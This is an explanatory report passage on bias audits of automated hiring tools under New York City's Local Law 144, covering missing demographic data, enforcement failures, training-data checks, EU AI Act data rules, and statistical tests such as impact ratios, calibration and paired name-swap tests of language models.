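The researchers found 25 reports for 2023, but matching 2024 reports for only 13 of them. The law requires a new audit every year while a tool is in use, but employers that have stopped using the tool don't need one, and the researchers may have missed some reports. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, which would make them less useful for detecting change.

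Comparing the two years was difficult even where both reports existed. Several employers and auditors posted the new report at the old web address, so the earlier one was lost unless somebody had archived it. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, and in 62% they could not find the type of job. Without a version number, they also could not tell whether a change in the ratios came from a change in the software. A public archive of numbered, dated audits in a standard format would solve most of these problems at little cost.

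#### Claims of fairness

Some companies have drawn much stronger conclusions from these audits than the data support. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. A dashboard for another tool marked every result green using only test data. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it did not know the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool on anything.

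These are examples of audit-washing, the use of a weak or narrow audit to make a system look fairer than anyone has shown it to be. Local Law 144 allows this because it requires numbers but gives no guidance on how to interpret them. A pass mark alone would not prevent it, because a tool could meet the mark using invented data.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. In several audits, these applicants outnumbered those whose group was known. The auditor leaves them out of the rates and reports only their number.

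Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Let x be the number of applicants whose race is unknown. For any one racial group, the lowest possible selection rate occurs if all x belong to that group and the tool rejected every one of them. The highest occurs if they all belong to it and the tool selected every one. This gives the bounds:

selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

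Here "selected" and "applicants" count only the people known to belong to the group. Dividing each bound by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, a tool shortlisted 60 of 200 white applicants and 21 of 100 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.7. If there were another 50 applicants of unknown race, the selection rate for Black applicants could be as low as 14% (21 ÷ 150), if all 50 were Black and none was shortlisted, or as high as 47% (71 ÷ 150), if all 50 were Black and all were shortlisted. Against the white rate of 30%, the ratio would lie between 0.47 and 1.58. At the upper end, Black applicants would be the most selected group, and white applicants would have a ratio of 0.63.

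The range depends on what one assumes about the missing people:

| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 21% | 0.70 |
| All are Black, and the tool selected anywhere from none to all | 14% to 47% | 0.47 to 1.58 |
| One-third are Black, as among the known applicants, and the tool selected anywhere from none to all of these | 18% to 32% | 0.60 to 1.08 |
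| Any number are Black, but the tool is known to have selected 15 of the 50 | 16% to 31% | 0.52 to 1.04 |

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8 under the assumption in the second row. The figure fell to 28% under the milder assumption in the third row, that people of unknown race or sex are distributed like everyone else.

Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8, and neither estimates how many tools breach the four-fifths rule. The 70% also includes some very small groups, such as Native Hawaiians, for whom a handful of missing applicants can produce almost any ratio. The missing people are also unlikely to all belong to one group. The 28% may not be realistic either. Gerchick and colleagues reviewed research on how employers collect such data and concluded that people who do not state their race or sex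 probably differ from those who do.

The calculation also holds the comparison group's rate fixed, so even the wider range does not quite reach the worst case. If the 50 missing people in the example were 25 Black applicants the tool rejected and 25 white applicants it selected, the ratio would be 0.44.

A good published ratio can therefore depend heavily on who is left out of the audit. The city's rules offer an invented audit of a CV screener as a model. In it, Black applicants have a ratio of 0.84, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the audit leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all 250 were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio would be 0.51.

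Auditors could easily narrow these ranges, because they can usually see whether the tool selected an applicant even when they don't know the applicant's race. The last row of the table uses this information. If the tool selected 15 of the 50 applicants whose race is unknown, at most 15 people can raise the Black selection rate and at most 35 can lower it, which cuts the width of the range by about half. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the number of selected applicants whose race is unknown along with the bounds, but Local Law 144 requires neither. The city also forbids auditors to infer missing race or sex data from other information. This avoids errors in guessing, but it means employers can do little except persuade more applicants to answer the question.

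### How the city has enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. DCWP had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

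The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which conducted a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection and would probably gain business from stricter enforcement. They add that the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union. DCWP's review therefore could not have caught an employer that had published nothing.

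DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find other violations, but complaints often did not reach it. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and operators sent 75% of them to the wrong place. One operator told a caller to complain to the employer. Callers who reached DCWP would still have had trouble, because DCWP asks in its guidance for the name and type of the tool. Applicants would normally learn this from the employer's notice, if at all, and an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to have sent one.

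DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because DCWP had found one problem where the state found 17, and it received few complaints through a system that lost most of the test calls.

Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also agreed to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals leave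 the problem of null compliance largely unaddressed, because only an active search could find employers that use a covered tool and publish nothing. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no power to search this way. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP had the power but had rarely used it.

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner in early 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has since increased the department's budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive agency with a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's strategy for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. Enforcement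 of Local Law 144 will have to compete with the department's other priorities, which include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The extra staff will make the most difference if DCWP starts looking for employers that have never published an audit, which it earlier refused to do.

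## What should an audit of the training data cover?

Local Law 144 requires auditors to calculate selection rates, but it does not require them to examine a tool's training data. That data may explain a gap between groups, or reveal a bias that the rates don't show. It consists of examples, such as old job applications. Each example usually has features, which describe the person, and a label, which is the answer the software should learn to give, such as "hired" or "rejected". Bias can come from who is in the data, how people made the labels, what the labels measure, and what the features reveal.

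### Missing and thinly represented groups

Software tends to make more mistakes about groups that are rare in its training data. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) says that when face detection software struggles with Black faces, its developers probably trained it largely on white people. To check for underrepresented groups, the auditor counts the examples from each group and each combination of groups, such as Black women, and compares the counts with the makeup of the population on which the deployer will use the tool.

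A group can be represented in proportion to its population and still have too few people in the training data. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) gives census figures in which Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders make up about 0.04% of New York City's population. If a tool were trained on 10,000 applicants who mirrored the city, about four would be from this group.

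Testing is also unreliable for small groups. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran experimental audits on US census survey data and left out any group with fewer than 25 people in the test data. Even with 25 people, a tool that judges 20 of them correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy for that group anywhere from about 61% to 91%. An auditor can pool several years of data or ask the vendor to collect more. If neither is possible, the auditor should name the group in the audit report and state that nobody has adequately tested the tool on it.

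### Past decisions used as labels

If the labels in the training data record recruiters' decisions, the software learns to imitate those decisions. High accuracy then does not show that the tool is fair, because a tool that copies biased decisions will score well when a vendor tests it against them.

Kusner and Loftus give an example from criminal justice, where a person's number of previous offences may partly reflect racial bias in policing. Labels that look more objective, such as whether someone repaid a loan, can have the same problem. If employers are reluctant to hire disabled people, disabled borrowers will find it harder to repay.

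The auditor should find out who made the labels and under what instructions, and then compare the labels given to similar people. Suppose recruiters advanced 40% of the men with a required certificate and five years' experience, but only 25% of the women with the same qualifications. The recruiters may have seen something the data leave out, so this gap would not prove discrimination. The auditor could remove names and other signs of sex from a sample of the applications and ask experienced recruiters to label them again. If the gap shrank, the original labels would be suspect.

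Labels based on job performance avoid some of this, but an employer has them only for the people it hired, so it never learns how well rejected applicants would have done. If it later retrains the tool on people the tool selected, the new version can repeat an early mistake.

### A convenient target: the health cost algorithm

Sometimes the labels are accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Ziad Obermeyer and three colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

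Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores that the algorithm gave 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. The researchers linked the scores to diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims so they could compare each prediction with the patient's health and later costs.

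They asked whether the same score meant the same thing for both groups. In their notation, R is the risk score, Y is the outcome of interest, and the algorithm is unbiased if the average outcome at each score is equal:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

This did not hold when Y was health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

The researchers then simulated a corrected algorithm. Starting at the cut-off, they replaced white patients just above it with sicker Black patients just below it, until the next pair was equally ill. The Black share of the patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured health by counting chronic conditions, so a different measure of need would give a different figure.

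The bias arose because the United States spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, who had better access to care. In the hospital's data, Black patients had 58% more chronic conditions on average, but their care cost only 12% more. They made more emergency visits and fewer outpatient visits.

An audit that checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted costs could therefore have passed it. Suppose the algorithm correctly predicts that a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $20,000. The auditor would find no error, although the Black patient, who is sicker, should have ranked higher. Obermeyer and colleagues note that cost appeared to be an effective proxy for health by some measures of predictive accuracy.

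Selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the cut-off. This implies that the algorithm selected roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients, an impact ratio of about 0.63 for white patients. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have suspected bias against white patients.

To catch this kind of error, an auditor has to ask what the tool should find, obtain a second measure of it, and compare that measure across groups among people with the same score. A hiring tool might predict how long a recruit will stay, as a convenient substitute for how well they will work. But people also leave because they lack childcare or colleagues treat them badly, and both problems may affect some groups more than others.

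These figures describe one hospital more than ten years ago and are not evidence about the tools on sale today. The study has since become a standard teaching example, and Stoyanovich and Wood assign it to data science students at New York University in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. In 2020 Kusner and Loftus used it to argue that developers should model the causes behind their data. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires vendors of high-risk systems to consider what their data are supposed to measure.

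### Features that reveal a protected trait

Deleting race or sex from the data does not prevent software from using them, because other features can carry the same information. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino mention spoken language, from which software could infer an applicant's ethnicity.

An auditor can test for such proxies by training a simple model to predict the protected trait from the remaining features. If its predictions are much better than chance, the features contain that information, but the hiring tool may not use it. The auditor can then remove one feature at a time and see whether the tool's scores change more for one group than for another.

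It can be hard to decide what to do about a proxy. Speaking Spanish may reveal an applicant's ethnicity, but it is also a real qualification for a job serving Spanish-speaking customers. Kusner and Loftus point out that most data are biased to some degree, so a developer who deletes everything suspect may have little left. They propose drawing a diagram of what causes what, for example whether a person's country of origin affects a visa decision directly or only through occupation. The diagram makes the developer's assumptions visible, but several diagrams can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge. An auditor should therefore ask the vendor to justify each strong proxy by its relevance to the job.

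### Documents to request

Most of these checks depend on records that only the vendor or deployer has.

| Document | What the auditor should learn from it | Possible warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Record of sources | where and when the data originated, and why someone first collected them | applicants from another country or a very different job |
| Labelling instructions | who made the labels, with what expertise, and how often they disagreed | labels copied from past hiring decisions without review |
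| Group counts | how many people from each group and combination are in the training and test data | large totals that hide very small combinations |
| List of exclusions | which records the vendor removed, and why | more removals from one group, such as CVs in an unusual format |
| Version history | what changed in the data, labels or model, and when | a retrained tool with an audit of the previous version |

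Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, offer a much longer list. Their toolkit, which academics developed with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, turns the EU AI Act's technical requirements into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. The questions include which languages a CV tool supports, how the vendor checked any translations, and whether the people who labelled the test data worked for the company. The toolkit is for vendors assessing themselves, but an outside auditor could use the same questions to request evidence. Its developers have yet to evaluate it in real use.

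The auditor should recount each group from the underlying records instead of relying on a summary. The population figures in some New York audits led Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells audit software, to suspect that the data came from outside the city. They recommend that regulators fully re-examine a small share of audited systems by running each one alongside its developers and auditors. This would give companies more reason to provide honest data and would cost far less than repeating every audit.

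### Article 10 and the draft European standard

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the amended text of the EU AI Act's main rules on data, which cover training data, validation data (used to adjust a model during development) and test data. Providers' data management must cover the data's origin, labelling and cleaning, and any remaining gaps. Providers must examine the data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and take appropriate measures against it. The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

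Article 10 covers the main sources of bias fairly well. Its most relevant requirement for the health cost algorithm is to formulate assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent." *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) links other clauses to inaccurate labels, insufficient data and harmful bias. But the article sets no minimum size for a group or maximum gap between groups. As with the Act's other requirements, most vendors will judge for themselves whether they comply.

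A European standard, prEN 18283, should eventually add detail. The Commission requested it to help companies apply the rules on data, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, and experts circulated a working draft in March 2026. The German standards body's project page, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists a draft dated November 2026. The standard covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design. Because it is still a draft, vendors cannot yet rely on it to show that they comply with the Act.

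DIN writes that the draft standard includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A company that had specified cost as its target might not regard the resulting racial gap as unwanted. The final standard will be more useful to auditors if it also requires companies to test whether the specification itself is fair.

The last stage of prEN 18283 could be quick. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure that lets the two bodies skip the usual formal vote if the public consultation ends positively. They would then leave any consultation comments for the next version. If the draft takes this route, a weakness in it could remain in the first published standard.

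### Sensitive data that companies lack or may not use

An auditor cannot count the people in each group without knowing who belongs to it. Many companies never ask applicants about race or disability, and some applicants decline to answer, which is why most of New York's published audits have gaps. The EU's limits on sensitive data apply to "special categories", which include ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so an auditor can usually compare men with women, or older with younger applicants, under ordinary data protection rules.

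The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the permission to use special categories of personal data for bias testing from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. It also extended the permission to deployers, on the grounds that their own actions can cause bias too. The permission is available before the main duties begin so that vendors can prepare.

Under the text on EUR-Lex, a company may use such data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict and document access, record why the processing was necessary, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. National Law Review reports that EU data protection authorities urged legislators in January 2026 to allow this processing only where strictly necessary. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the final agreement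 as reinstating that standard.

These safeguards protect applicants, but they make repeat audits harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the rules assume a company will bring in sensitive data briefly, measure the bias and then remove it, whereas AI agents need continuing checks. A hiring tool that the vendor updates regularly presents the same problem. Once the company has deleted the records, next year's auditor cannot recalculate last year's results, so the company should keep the group totals, the method and the code.

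The ban on access by other parties also hinders outside auditors. The auditor could write the code and have the company run it on its own computers, returning only group totals. The auditor would then have to trust that the company ran the code on the right data, unless a regulator checked.

Auditors can still do parts of an audit when group data are incomplete. Tomar compared five ways of training a model, four of them meant to reduce bias, and tested whether hiding people's race and sex labels during training and bias correction changed which one the audit recommended. The evaluation still used all the labels. Hiding some or all of them changed the recommendation in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%, partly because each run also sampled different people. The result suggests that a company with a limited budget should first collect reliable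 group data for its test set, but not that an auditor can measure bias without such data.

### Tools built on a general language model

Many of these checks are impossible when a vendor builds its hiring tool on another company's language model. The tool might use the model to extract information from CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. Neither the vendor nor the auditor can normally see what text the model learned from, so they cannot count the groups in it or examine how people labelled it.

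Punzi and colleagues explain that the AI Act only partly closes this gap. The model's maker must give the vendor high-level information about the model, its development and the sources of its data. The fuller technical documentation goes only to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A voluntary code of practice adds a standard form but largely keeps the same limits, and trade secrets can narrow disclosure further. The vendor is still legally responsible for the finished hiring tool.

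The vendor can ask for more by contract. Article 25 of the Act requires the vendor and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the vendor needs to comply. Punzi and colleagues report that the AI Office has not yet published the model contract terms it was encouraged to develop. A small vendor buying from a very large AI company may have little power to negotiate terms, although it can choose a different supplier. An openly available model allows more detailed tests of how it reaches a score, but access to the model does not by itself reveal its training data.

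An auditor can still examine everything the vendor adds. The vendor writes the prompt that tells the model what to look for, so the auditor can check whether it uses a convenient substitute, such as an unbroken work history. The auditor can also remove items from CVs to see which ones affect the score, and check whether the extraction step loses more information from some languages or layouts than others. Without any access to the training data, the auditor can test the finished tool for unequal treatment by submitting altered applications.

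The vendor's test data need particular attention. If the vendor adjusts its prompt until the model agrees with past recruiters, it can reintroduce their biases without training anything. The auditor should ask how the vendor chose the correct answers for its tests and which groups the test applicants came from. Punzi and colleagues apply Article 10 only to the test data, because their example vendor does no training of its own. Regulators might apply it more broadly, because the language model was itself trained.

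The vendor should also record which version of the model it used and test the tool again whenever the supplier changes the model. An auditor who has done all this can report how the tool treats the groups in the test data, but should state plainly that the audit did not examine the model's original training data.

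## How should a system's outputs be tested for bias?

An auditor who cannot see the training data can still test what the finished tool does with applicants. The four main tests need different information, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What it compares | What the auditor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | how often each group gets through | decisions, and each person's group | whether the right people got through |
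| Error rates | how often the tool is wrong about each group | also the true answer for everyone, including those rejected | errors in the "true" answers |
| Calibration | whether a score means the same for each group | scores, and later outcomes at each score | scores too crude to find a group's best people |
| Paired tests | the response to two applications that differ only in a group signal, such as a name | a way to run the tool on invented applications | bias that works through anything else in the application |

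### Selection rates and chance

Selection rates are the easiest of these to compare. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that an auditor can calculate impact ratios for a tool already in use without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. But a tool that selected people at random would also have ratios close to 1, given enough applicants.

The ratio also takes no account of how many people are behind it, so the auditor needs a significance test as well. The usual one for two selection rates is:

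z = (r₁ − r₂) ÷ √[r × (1 − r) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and r is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the tool treated the groups alike, z would fall outside the range −1.96 to 1.96 only about one time in 20. A result outside that range is called "significant at the 5% level".

In the earlier example of 300 applicants, this test and the four-fifths rule give opposite answers. At a large employer, they can disagree the other way round:

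| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) |
| Black applicants selected | 21 of 100 (21%) | 2,800 of 10,000 (28%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.45 to 1.08 | 0.90 to 0.97 |
| z | 1.66 | 3.6 |
| Below four-fifths? | yes | no |
| Significant at 5%? | no | yes |

The confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. At the small employer, it runs from severe disadvantage to a slight advantage for Black applicants. The auditor should report that the ratio is below four-fifths but that there is too little data to rule out chance, and should not record the result as a pass. If the same rates continued until the employer had about 425 applicants, the gap would become statistically significant, so the auditor should recommend repeating the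 test at that point.

At the large employer, chance is a very poor explanation for the gap. The gap is only two percentage points, but the tool would have picked 200 more Black applicants if it had selected them at the same rate as white applicants. The auditor should report the disparity as small but real and ask the employer what job-related reason there is for it.

The four-fifths rule and a significance test disagree in both directions in New York City's example audit of a CV screener, in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*. The tool selected 215 of 412 white men and 95 of 226 Black men. The ratio for Black men is 0.806, just above four-fifths, but z is about 2.45. The tool also selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.789 and a z of only 0.89. An auditor who flagged only ratios below 0.8 would flag the result for Native American women and miss the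 one for Black men, where the evidence of a gap is much stronger.

### Tools that produce scores

Local Law 144 requires audits of scoring tools to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This amounts to assuming that the employer will advance the top half of applicants, which few employers do.

Comparing the shares of each group that score above the average can be badly misleading, as Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show in *Local Law 144*. They work for Holistic AI, a company that audits AI systems. In one of their invented examples, two groups both average 50 points, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose the standard deviations are 6 and 14. Half of each group scores above 50, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer's cut-off is 60, about 5% of the first group and 24% of the second get through, a ratio of 0.20. If the cut-off is 40,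 the second group is at a disadvantage, with a ratio of 0.80.

Filippi and colleagues found milder versions of this in data on 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten scoring models and passed everyone who scored at least 50 out of 100. They checked each model for sex and for ethnicity, making 20 checks. In three checks, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for some group but the median did not. In one model, candidates of two or more races had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

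The direction of a gap between groups can depend on the cut-off score. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. With a cut-off of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. These estimates are imprecise, but an employer free to choose the cut-off could have reported any of the three results.

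When the employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should calculate selection rates at that cut-off. If the cut-off varies by job, a graph of the impact ratio at every plausible cut-off is more informative than any single figure. Filippi and colleagues also propose two summaries, the average ratio over all cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. In the model just described, the ratio for Black candidates was at least 0.8 at only a third of the cut-offs. Both summaries should give more weight to the cut-offs that employers use.

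New York City had already revised this calculation once, after public comments, according to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). The first draft compared groups' average scores, a method that Filippi and colleagues found detected even less bias.

### Small and overlapping groups

Comparing men with women and then Black with white applicants can miss a bias against people who belong to two groups at once. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 50 white men, 30 white women, 30 Black men and 50 Black women. The selection rate is 40% for men, for women, for white applicants and for Black applicants, so both comparisons give a ratio of 1. But the rate for white women and Black men is 30%, which is 0.6 times the 50% rate for white men and Black women.

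VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes an experiment with about 361,000 fictitious CVs in which leading language models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. Local Law 144 requires ratios for combinations of race and sex, which is one of its better features.

Comparing more groups produces more false alarms, a problem that also affects the low ratios in New York's published audits. A full audit compares 20 groups with the group selected at the highest rate in their category. If an unbiased tool had an independent 5% chance of a significant result in each comparison, it would have a 64% chance of at least one. Real comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough guide. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in hiring, lending and hospital triage, makes the related point that the gap between the best-treated and worst-treated of many groups needs correcting for the number of groups, or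 noise will look like bias. The impact ratio has the same problem because its comparison group is always the one with the highest observed selection rate.

A common correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, z would have to exceed about 3.0, so the z of 2.45 for Black men in the city's example would no longer be significant. But a test this strict will also miss real disparities. A better approach is to choose a few main comparisons before seeing the data and treat any other large gap as a lead to check in new data.

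Some groups are too small for any test. In the city's second example, an audit of a "culture fit" score, two of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women scored above the median, for a ratio of 0.67. If a third had scored above it, the ratio would have been 1.00.

The rule that lets auditors leave out groups below 2% of the data does not solve this. That example has 168 people, so a group of four is 2.4% and the auditor has to calculate its ratio. With 100,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a precise estimate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the rule because it can exclude the groups most exposed to bias. Men of two or more races, for instance, are 1.6% of New Yorkers but number more than 105,000. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a minimum share. For groups below that minimum, the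 auditor could publish the counts without a ratio and combine several years of data.

### Error rates and calibration

To find out whether a tool rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than from another, the auditor checks each decision against whether the applicant was actually qualified. Selection rates cannot show this. The false negative rate is the share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom it lets through.

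Which error matters more depends on the decision. A false negative denies a job applicant an interview, while a false positive mostly wastes some of the employer's time. For a tool that predicts reoffending, a false positive can keep someone in jail, which is why ProPublica concentrated on that error.

Employers cannot calculate either error rate from their own records, because the records do not show how rejected applicants later performed. An employer could interview a random sample of applicants from below the cut-off, or ask experts to judge anonymised applications. Expert judgement also has limits. In *AgentFairBench*, experts agreed with the benchmark's "correct" answers 92% of the time in lending and 88% in hiring, but only 67% in triage. A clinician objected that triage decides the order in which patients are seen and does not turn any of them down.

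Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. Obermeyer and colleagues used this test on the health cost algorithm. For a tool that only passes or rejects people, the nearest equivalent is the positive predictive value, the share of people it selects who turn out to be qualified. Employers can estimate this more easily because they only need to follow up the people selected.

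A calibrated tool can still be unfair. Suppose 20% of one group's applicants are qualified, and the tool gives every applicant in that group a score of 20%. The tool is calibrated for that group because the score matches the share who are qualified. But an employer with a cut-off of 50% would reject all of them, including the qualified ones. An auditor should therefore also check whether the scores separate qualified from unqualified applicants equally well in each group.

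### Why the measures conflict

A tool generally cannot satisfy all these measures at once when the groups differ in their base rate, the share of people who are qualified. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed this in 2017 for tools that predict reoffending, using a formula that follows from the definitions:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the formula, FPR is the false positive rate, p is the group's base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. Qualified people make up a share p of the group, and the tool selects a share 1 − FNR of them, so the qualified people selected are p(1 − FNR) of the group. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of unqualified to qualified people among those selected, gives the unqualified people selected as a share of the group. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group that is unqualified,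 gives the false positive rate.

Take a hiring tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups. It is equally reliable about the people it selects, and it misses the same share of good applicants. With 10,000 applicants from each group, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qualified applicants | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Qualified and selected | 3,500 | 1,400 |
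| Unqualified and selected | 875 | 350 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | 4.4% |
| Selection rate | 43.75% | 17.5% |

An unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to be selected as one from group B. The impact ratio for group B is 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold. To match group A's selection rate, the tool would have to select 4,375 people from group B, of whom at most 2,000 could be qualified. The conflict would disappear if the base rates were equal. A more accurate tool would not be enough. If it never selected an unqualified person, the false positive rate would be zero for both groups, but with the same false negative rate it would select 35% of group A and 14% of group B, so the impact ratio would still be 0.4.

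An auditee could describe this tool as fair or unfair by choosing which line to publish. The auditor should therefore choose the main measure before testing and explain the choice by identifying who could be harmed. For a CV screener, the main measure would usually be the selection rate, because disparate impact law starts there, and also the false negative rate if the data allow it. For a tool that offers patients extra care, it would be calibration against their health needs. The auditor should also ask whether biased judgements of who is qualified explain part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.2.

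Equalising a measure across groups can also make a system less accurate. In Tomar's experiments on census data, one bias-reduction method set a different cut-off for each group so that their error rates would match. It narrowed the gap in error rates across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 percentage points, but accuracy fell by 13.3 points, both overall and for the worst-served combination. The overall loss was 5.7 points on the measure the method was designed to optimise, which counts both kinds of error equally. If an audit report included only the narrower gap, the result would look like an improvement.

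### Paired tests

Paired tests apply the old correspondence test to software. The auditor submits two applications that are identical except for a signal of a trait such as race, so differences in base rates between groups cannot affect the comparison. The test needs no data on real applicants' race or later performance, and a consistent difference between the paired results is direct evidence that the signal affects the tool.

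Paired tests cannot detect most disparate impact. As Gaebler and colleagues explain, a tool that deleted every name before reading an application would pass a name-swap test, but could still mark applicants down for other details that correlate with race. When they removed names and pronouns from the teaching applications in their study, the impact ratios hardly changed, and language models could still infer applicants' race and sex from the rest. An auditor should therefore use both paired tests and selection rates from real use.

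#### What tests of language models have found

In a 2024 study, University of Washington researchers found that three language models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time when ranking CVs, and never favoured names associated with Black men over those associated with white men.

The largest recent comparison found that the direction of bias in hiring decisions has changed. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically white, and the model answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, answered "yes" for white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01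 points, though two of those nine results would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing 14 models. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

The right significance test here uses only the pairs in which the two candidates received different answers. If b is the number of pairs in which only the white name got a yes, and c the number in which only the Black name did, the statistic is:

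χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

For GPT-3.5, b was 953 and c was 443, so the statistic is about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. But the model's output was yes for about 91% of candidates, so the impact ratio for Black names would be roughly 0.98. The four-fifths rule flags only ratios below 0.8, so it is far too insensitive to detect this kind of bias.

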